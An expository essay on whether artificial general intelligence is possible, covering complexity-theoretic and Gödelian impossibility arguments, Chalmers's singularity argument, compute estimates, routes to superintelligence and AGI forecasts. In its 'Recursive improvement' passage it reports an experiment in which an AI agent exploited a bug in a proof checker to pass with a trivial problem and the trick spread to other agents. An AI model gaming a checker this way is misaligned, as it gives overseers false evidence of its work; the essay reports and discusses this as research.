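van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thinking is a form of computation. A program that behaves like a person is then possible in principle. What they claim to prove is that nobody could find such a program in a realistic time by learning from examples.

Their proof uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, $n$. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. If the time grows like $2^n$, adding one to $n$ doubles the time. When $n$ is 50, $n^2$ is 2,500, while $2^n$ is about a million billion.

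A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, as with a finished jigsaw puzzle. It belongs to P if a solution is also quick to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most computer scientists believe they are. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

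Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly draw samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and each sample pairs a situation $s$ with something a human might do in it. The samples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program $A$, no longer than a set limit, that has a reasonable probability of meeting this condition:

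$$p \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

- $p$ is the probability that the program, given a randomly drawn situation, does something that a human might do in it.
- $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a human might show in situation $s$.
- $|B_s|/|B|$ is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
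- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$.

If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their Ingenia theorem is that even this easy-sounding version is intractable.

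They prove it using another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Each sample is a string of $n$ bits followed by one more bit, the answer. Either some short, fast program can work out the answer from the string every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true.

Ciphers show why that is difficult. A cipher with a secret key can turn each string into an answer. A short program containing the key gets every answer right, but the answers look random to anyone without the key.

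Now suppose someone had a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method samples, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that no short program can beat chance.

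If the learning method is fast, all of these steps are fast, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method can exist.

### Whether human behaviour is that hard to learn

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning during this argument. At first, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples, including the output of ciphers. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on ciphers. It would then give wrong answers in Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

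The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would imply that no program could feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Yet programs had learned to do this well by 2012. Guerzhoy notes that the reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof shows only that some patterns are easy to produce but infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have broadly accepted since the 1980s.

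Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules and speakers mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can use such structure even if it would fail on arbitrary data. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the theorem as a proof about AGI, because van Rooij and colleagues never show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn.

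One way to try to repair the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including a cipher, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the written working, the pattern may become learnable. If the data leave out a secret key, obviously neither a machine nor another person could learn the pattern from them. That failure is of little interest, and it would still leave the machine equal to other people.

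The proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. The restriction doesn't help much, because a fast program can also produce endless gibberish that no human would write. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restate the conclusion without discussing the objection, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

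Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out building AGI without imitating people. AI-by-Learning counts a behaviour as a success only if a human might show it, so a chess program would fail whenever it found a brilliant move that no human would consider, whereas reinforcement learning rewards such moves. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers human-level systems as well as human-like ones, but a system could surpass people at most tasks without imitating them. The theorem would then be a reason to expect a capable AI to behave in alien ways, but not to expect it to be less capable than people.

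Guerzhoy (2026) has since added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A defender of the theorem could accept the unlikely event, since nobody would be around to discuss the question on a planet where it hadn't happened. Evolution also didn't have to copy the behaviour of an existing creature, so its success doesn't refute the theorem. But it counts against the broader claim that producing a human-level mind would take longer than the sun will last.

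### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some NP-hard problems take to solve. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ unknowns, each either true or false. Each condition in the puzzle involves three unknowns, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ attempts. According to the hypothesis, even the best algorithm needs time that grows like $2^{cn}$ in the hardest cases, where $c$ is some fixed number above zero.

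The New York Times reported OpenAI's refutation in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The 2^o(n) in Anthropic's title means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. This leaves P versus NP open, because a running time can be far below $2^n$ and still outgrow every fixed power of $n$, as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ does.

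| Size $n$ | $n^3$ steps | $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | about 1,000 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 400 | 64 million | about 1 million | about $10^{120}$ |
| 10,000 | 1 million million | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{3010}$ |

At size 400, a laptop could finish $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps in an instant, but no computer could ever finish $2^n$. At size 10,000, even $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer performing a billion billion steps a second.

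The refutation doesn't affect the Ingenia theorem itself, which depends on NP-hardness and not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The theorem rules out fast learning only if P and NP are different and fast algorithms that make random choices can't solve every problem in NP. Neither assumption has been refuted. The refutation also doesn't provide a fast way to learn human behaviour, because rewriting a learning problem as a 3-SAT puzzle can make it so much larger that the gain in speed disappears.

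The refutation weakens the inference from the theorem to what is possible in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues write that learning human-level behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data for all but trivially simple situations. If P and NP are different, the time needed for an NP-hard problem must eventually outgrow every fixed power of $n$, but it could do so slowly, and the theorem doesn't establish how large a problem must be before solving it becomes impractical. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a common reason to expect much faster growth, but it has now been refuted.

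Its failure is also a small reason to doubt that P and NP are different. People believed the hypothesis partly because decades of work had produced no algorithm that refuted it, and they believe that P and NP are different partly for the same kind of reason. But this second claim is logically weaker, so it can be true even if the hypothesis is false.

Hard problems are often manageable in practice. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. This fits Guerzhoy's objection, because people design codes, unlike their everyday behaviour, to be hard to learn from examples.

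### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that an ordinary computer could in principle do everything a human mind does, but the philosopher John Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose deny it. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) traces their argument to Lucas's work of 1961 and Penrose's of 1989 and 1994. The argument starts from Gödel's theorem. For any consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, so $G$ is true.

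Suppose, then, that a computer program could prove exactly what a human mathematician can. The program would correspond to some formal system $F$, with its own sentence $G$. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true, but the program can't prove it, so the program doesn't match the mathematician. Since the same reasoning applies to any program, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program can match the human mind.

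The standard reply is that the mathematician hasn't seen that $G$ is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that $G$ is true, the mathematician would also have to know that $F$ is consistent, and Gödel showed that $F$ cannot prove this if it is consistent. Mathematicians may have good reasons to believe that a simple system is consistent, but this $F$ would have to contain everything a human mind can prove, and it might be far too complicated for anyone to check.

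Mathematicians can be wrong about consistency. The German logician Gottlob Frege published axioms meant as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. If human mathematical thinking is sometimes inconsistent, a program that matched it would be inconsistent too, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

Lucas answered that people correct their contradictions when they find them, while an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But programmers can also write a program that withdraws a conclusion when it leads to a contradiction. Penrose limited the argument to results that mathematicians can establish beyond doubt. Mathematicians would still need to know that this standard never leads them to accept a contradiction.

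Turing had already considered this kind of objection in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has limits, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently believe this sentence" creates a similar limit for a person. Everyone else can see that it is true, while Lucas can't believe it without contradicting himself, but this doesn't make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas.

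Rapaport quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who asks what sort of human the machine is supposed to match. A real mathematician proves only a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a computer could print the same list. The argument therefore has to be about an ideal mathematician who never dies or makes a mistake, and AGI doesn't have to match that ideal.

### Which kind of "never" each argument would prove

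If Lucas and Penrose were right, AGI would be impossible in principle for ordinary computers, but not necessarily for other machines. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows human thinking to be computation in some sense, though not a kind that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. Engineers might one day build a device that works the way the brain does.

If the Ingenia theorem applied to human behaviour, no method that learns to imitate people could produce AGI in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program could exist, but argue that nobody could find it in a feasible amount of time.

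Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever achieve AGI, which sounds like a stronger conclusion. But they accept that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, and they argue instead that nobody can obtain the necessary models. Their argument, too, would therefore put AGI permanently out of reach in practice without showing that it is impossible in principle.

People who doubt that AGI is possible can't simply combine these arguments, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is ordinary computation. If Lucas and Penrose are right, that assumption is false.

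## The view that machines can match and pass human intelligence

The failure of these proofs doesn't show that AGI is possible, so people who expect it need their own arguments. The best-known are in the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, followed by AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", since a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines could stop the process at any point.

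### Copying the brain

Chalmers treats the brain, like any other organ, as a machine whose parts interact according to physical laws. He expects that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Such a system would count as human-level AI.

Lucas, Penrose and Searle would each reject part of this view. Chalmers replies to Lucas and Penrose that an AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer and could use the same physical processes as the brain. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps control behaviour and can't be copied. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the question settled.

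The weakest part of the argument is the prediction that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a simulation can match physical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is close to the unproved Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. An emulation wouldn't have to copy every particle and might need only the neurons and their connections, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. So the argument is a good reason to think human-level AI is possible in principle, but a weaker reason to think anyone will build it this way.

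### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Chalmers argues that because people can plan, they should in principle be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument by comparing AI to flight, since birds, bats and insects flew long before people built aeroplanes.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument from evolution tacitly assumes that engineers are good at finding what a blind search has found. Evidence for that assumption has to come from somewhere other than evolution, and anyone who is already confident enough in engineers hardly needs the argument.

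They also object that the evolution of intelligence on Earth seems to be no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere.

The strength of this objection depends on an unresolved dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people learns that her room is among the first ten and wonders how the coin landed.

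According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of everyone who exists. Her room was certain to be among the first ten if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of this if it landed tails. So

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she sees her room number. Seeing the number cancels this out, leaving even odds.

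If we accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption, we can't infer from our existence whether intelligence is hard to evolve. If we also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, intelligence is almost certainly not extremely hard to evolve, because otherwise far fewer observers would exist. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that this conclusion would hold even against contrary evidence a trillion trillion times stronger. They acknowledge that some people will object to learning so much about biology from so little observation, and it seems unwise to rest the case for AI on this argument.

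Other animals provide better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants became intelligent on their own branches. None of this had to happen for humans to exist, so it suggests that these abilities are not extraordinarily hard to evolve. But this evidence doesn't cover whatever happened before that ancestor, including the evolution of the first neurons, or the final step from a crow's or an elephant's abilities to a human's, which happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible, although the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

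The selection effect weakens the evidence about how hard the problem is, but one example is still enough to show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. The effect doesn't apply to AI progress, because people would be here to discuss machine learning whether or not computers had learned to write programs and prove theorems. That success is therefore evidence about how hard those abilities are to produce.

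### Counting the operations

Engineers could try to rerun evolution on a computer instead of relying on their own ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about $10^{25}$ neurons, many of them in insects. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would require between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed $10^{16}$. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by leaving out processes unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of $10^5$ or $10^{25}$.

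In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated two totals for a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed that a brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations per second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain has by then performed about

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}$$

operations. For all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, her estimate was about $10^{41}$.

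Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

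| What the operations cover | Number of operations |
|---|---|
| One human life up to about 32 (Cotra) | $10^{24}$ |
| Training most of the 2026 Claude models | below $10^{26}$ |
| The evolution of nervous systems (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ |
| The same, from Shulman and Bostrom's range over a one-year run | $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |

Developers can therefore already train a model with as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood, and perhaps a hundred times more. If Cotra's estimate for the brain is roughly right, a model that learns less efficiently than a child has enough computation, so it must have a worse learning method or lack something the child has from birth. But the estimate could be wrong by several powers of ten, and an operation on a chip may do more or less useful work than the neural activity she counted as equivalent.

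The comparison doesn't show that $10^{24}$ operations should be enough for AGI. A baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random weights, so the figure for one lifetime leaves out most of what went into making a human.

Developers have trained models to program and do advanced mathematics using about a million billion times fewer operations than Cotra estimates evolution used, so those abilities don't require repeating evolution. But the models learned from human writing, which evolution did not have, and the comparison doesn't show how capable such training can make them.

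### Why progress might not stop at the human level

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. The machines it designed could design even better ones, and Good thought there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. In 1965, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be built by 2000.

Chalmers breaks this reasoning into smaller steps. The first, from human-level AI to something better, depends on how people produce the first human-level AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to make every child a genius. Copying a brain has the same limitation, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning, by contrast, is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because developers who reached human level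 with it could then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Anyone who denies this step must hold either that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build intelligent machines stops exactly at our own level. Either would be an odd coincidence, because the human brain is limited to about 20 watts of power and to a size that fits through the birth canal, and a data centre has neither limit.

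The step to superintelligence needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He illustrates how it could fail. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains multiply to

$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

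so the machines would go on improving for ever and never get more than about 21 per cent past the starting point.

Speed could have the opposite effect. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. All of the infinitely many doublings fit into

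$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Physical limits would keep machine intelligence from growing forever, but Chalmers thinks it could far exceed human intelligence, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

Critics of the linear model might object that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning here. Chalmers answers that his argument works without a single scale of intelligence, as long as one ability, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that ability. Programming ability could then explode, and any ability correlated with it would rise too. He finds this more plausible for science than for wisdom or happiness. Such an explosion could produce a strange intelligence, with enormous strengths and some remaining weaknesses.

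### The advantages of running on a computer

Even without any new idea about how to think, a human-level AI would have some advantages over a person. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow as computers improve:

- It can take in and produce information much faster, reading several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, or pursue many lines of thought at once.
- It can hold far more in working memory and memorise far more text.
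- It can move to a better computer.
- Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.
- Its copies can share what they learn directly.

The ability to copy a trained model may be the most important advantage machines have. Fifteen years of training produces one surgeon, who eventually retires, whereas a company that trained a model to the same standard in some kind of desk work could start a hundred thousand copies the next morning, then train all of them on what each had learned by evening.

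These advantages multiply the abilities a system already has but don't add new ones, so a million copies of a chess program still couldn't write a letter. Genewein and colleagues also mention a possible disadvantage that the computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggested. People can exchange information only slowly, through speech and writing, which forces them to build compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can take in everything might never need to form them.

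How many copies could run depends on what researchers call effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with how well programs use it. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates, for the computing power that a dollar buys, for investment in hardware, and for the efficiency of algorithms:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

The estimated yearly growth in effective compute, rounded down, is a factor of 10. If that rate continued for ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, and for every copy of an AI system that can run today, more copies could run than there are people on Earth.

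Investment is the least likely of the three to keep growing at this rate. It would have to rise about 9,500-fold in a decade, and the largest technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Genewein and colleagues also work out what would happen without that growth. They conservatively estimate a combined gain of 4 times a year from better hardware and algorithms, so a computing job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. Today's most expensive AI work would become cheap even if no better model ever appeared. Nobody knows how much ability each tenfold increase in effective compute adds, so it is uncertain whether better models will appear.

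### Four ways from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which developers could follow at the same time.

**Scaling.** Developers could keep making models, datasets and computers larger. They may run out of good human text before 2030, and of affordable energy and chips later. They could partly make up for the shortage of text by letting a model search for a long time for good answers, then training the next model to produce such answers directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, learning from games against itself. The method suits subjects in which a program can check how good an answer is. In other subjects, training a model repeatedly on its own output may make it worse.

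**New methods.** If present methods stall, researchers might find better ones. Genewein and colleagues think this route is nearly impossible to forecast. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that models trained mainly on human ideas can recombine those ideas but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. He thinks a model trained only on texts from before Newton would almost certainly never arrive at general relativity. Nobody has properly tested this "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, and the example sets a high bar, since humanity took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein. If Lerchner is right, a new kind of system would have to test its ideas against the physical world, where many experiments can't be sped up.

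**Groups.** Large organisations already do what no individual could, and millions of AGIs working together might do the same. They could also avoid some human bottlenecks. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups could reach superintelligence even if the abstraction barrier held each member at about the human level. That seems too optimistic for groups of copies, because adding members won't help if none of them can form new concepts. Human groups benefit from their members knowing different things, and it is unclear how much near-identical models would gain from working together.

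**Recursive improvement.** AI could speed up AI research, as Good imagined. But a self-improving system needs a reliable way to tell which version of itself is better, and this becomes hard once humans can no longer judge the system. In one experiment described by Genewein and colleagues, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Some of the other agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improving system with a flawed test could likewise get better only at passing the test.

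Governments could also deliberately slow progress on any of these routes, although economic and military competition makes that difficult. Genewein and colleagues don't estimate how likely any route is to succeed, and they treat the size of each obstacle as an open question. But they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems are included.

### Diminishing returns

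In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require sustained, accelerating growth, a strong assumption that its supporters haven't justified. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at a steady rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points to tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, where performance has improved only roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

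Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder, but reply that AI changes the supply of researchers. Training 18 times as many people takes decades, but if effective compute grew tenfold a year, 18 times as many AI researchers could run after about 15 months. This answers only part of the objection, because the extra researchers would still have to wait for experiments, chip factories and large training runs.

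Whether progress in computer chess looks steady or explosive depends on the scale. Ratings rise steadily as computers get faster, but every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. Chalmers anticipated this difficulty and concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. The measure therefore has to track something people would recognise as far greater intelligence.

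Economists and forecasters have tried to reduce the dispute to one number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines it as

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of the effort put into AI research}}$$

If AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed, more efficient algorithms would allow more or faster AI researchers to run on the same chips. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, leading to an explosion, but if $r$ is below 1, each takes longer and progress fizzles out.

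Estimates of $r$ from past data may be too high, because some algorithms help more when developers also enlarge the training run, which they couldn't do with a fixed number of chips. Davidson thinks the error is small. In his invented example, an apparent threefold gain in efficiency falls to 2.5-fold after correction. But even that would lower $r$ by about 17 per cent, which matters if $r is close to 1. An estimate of 1.1, for example, would fall to about 0.92, and the predicted explosion would become a fizzle.

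Outsiders can't yet measure $r$ well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

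*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, offers another, less dramatic explanation for the recent speed-up. It observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and that each company sped up only once. OpenAI's acceleration came with reinforcement learning for reasoning, before AI agents were good enough to help much with research, so Anthropic's may be the same advance arriving later.

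Better algorithms seem to account for much of the recent progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many recent gains came from algorithms and not only from more computation. He expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. If he is right, the rising cost of larger training runs is a weaker obstacle than it looked, though better algorithms may themselves get harder to find.

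### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had spent decades redesigning them. Organisations change slowly, and with good reason when mistakes could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also question how far machines can surpass human ability. There is a lot of room to do so in chess, but they think tasks such as forecasting elections are hard largely because the world is unpredictable, which greater intelligence can't change. They also think AI should be compared with people who have good tools, since human power has always come mainly from technology.

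Their point about adoption is persuasive, but it concerns AI's effects rather than its capabilities. A laboratory could build a system that surpasses people at nearly every cognitive task, and hospitals and courts could still take thirty years to make full use of it. The system might shorten the delay somewhat by redesigning organisations, but it couldn't make regulators or customers trust it.

The argument about headroom does bear on whether superintelligence is possible, but its strength varies by subject. Nobody can forecast a coin toss better than chance, so a superintelligence would be no better at it than a child. Mathematics is different, because a proof either exists or doesn't, and AI systems have now found proofs that people with computers had sought for decades. Genewein and colleagues agree that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, since it would still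 have to wait for slow experiments and work with imperfect measurements. They define superintelligence as a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about enough subjects, a system could be far more capable than any person and still not meet that definition.

### Forecasts

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He defines this as an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, without requiring exceptional achievements. *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. His definition is stricter because it includes abilities like Einstein's.

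The two dates are close although the definitions differ, so if both men are right, AI will take a year or two to go from typical human ability to the best that any human has managed. Both co-founded DeepMind, so they know about systems outsiders haven't seen, but their company also benefits when people expect AGI soon.

Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's onetime date of 2021 for the singularity were both much too early. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Legg's and Hassabis's dates fall more than ten years before 2040, the end of those three decades.

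Researchers as a group have been more cautious. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, before most of the recent progress. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey a year earlier had given 2060. But when Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two questions should have had similar answers. The gap of 69 years suggests that many researchers had no settled view of what they were predicting.

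## Whether present methods are enough, and whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think even Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are too late, because AGI is already here. Others think AI still lacks something that larger models and more training won't supply. Both groups are arguing about the same models. By 2026, several of the sceptics' predictions were old enough to check.

### What the sceptics expected to fail

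Yann LeCun argues that a system can't learn how the world works mainly from text. He says it needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what different actions would change. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of pushing a table, which also moves an object on it. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

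He has also compared amounts of data. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, which gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

That was roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of early 2024. But most of what a child sees at one moment is the same as a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any of it. The comparison is a reason to think text leaves things out, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires them.

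LeCun also argues that errors accumulate as a model's answer gets longer. If each piece of text has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, an answer of $n$ pieces stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. When $e$ is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 pieces is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces only about 0.004 per cent. If that described today's models, they could hardly ever write a long proof.

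Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He expects systems that keep learning from their own experience to overtake language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver wrote that what AI could learn from human data was approaching a limit in mathematics, programming and science, and that new theorems lay beyond that limit.

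The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are good at giving rough answers when mistakes do little harm, but are too unreliable to trust when mistakes are serious. He thought larger models wouldn't fix this, and that engineers would have to combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, calls deep neural networks poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. This criticism is harder to check because Sublime describes AGI as an agent that far surpasses the most gifted human minds, which most other writers would call superintelligence. A system could match an ordinary adult at everything without disproving the claim.

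### The claim that AGI is here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They say general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has. It also doesn't have to work the way human intelligence does. Their evidence includes a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. They answer the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by saying that people do too.

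That is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but a weaker one to Marcus, who complains about how often models go wrong and how hard their errors are to detect.

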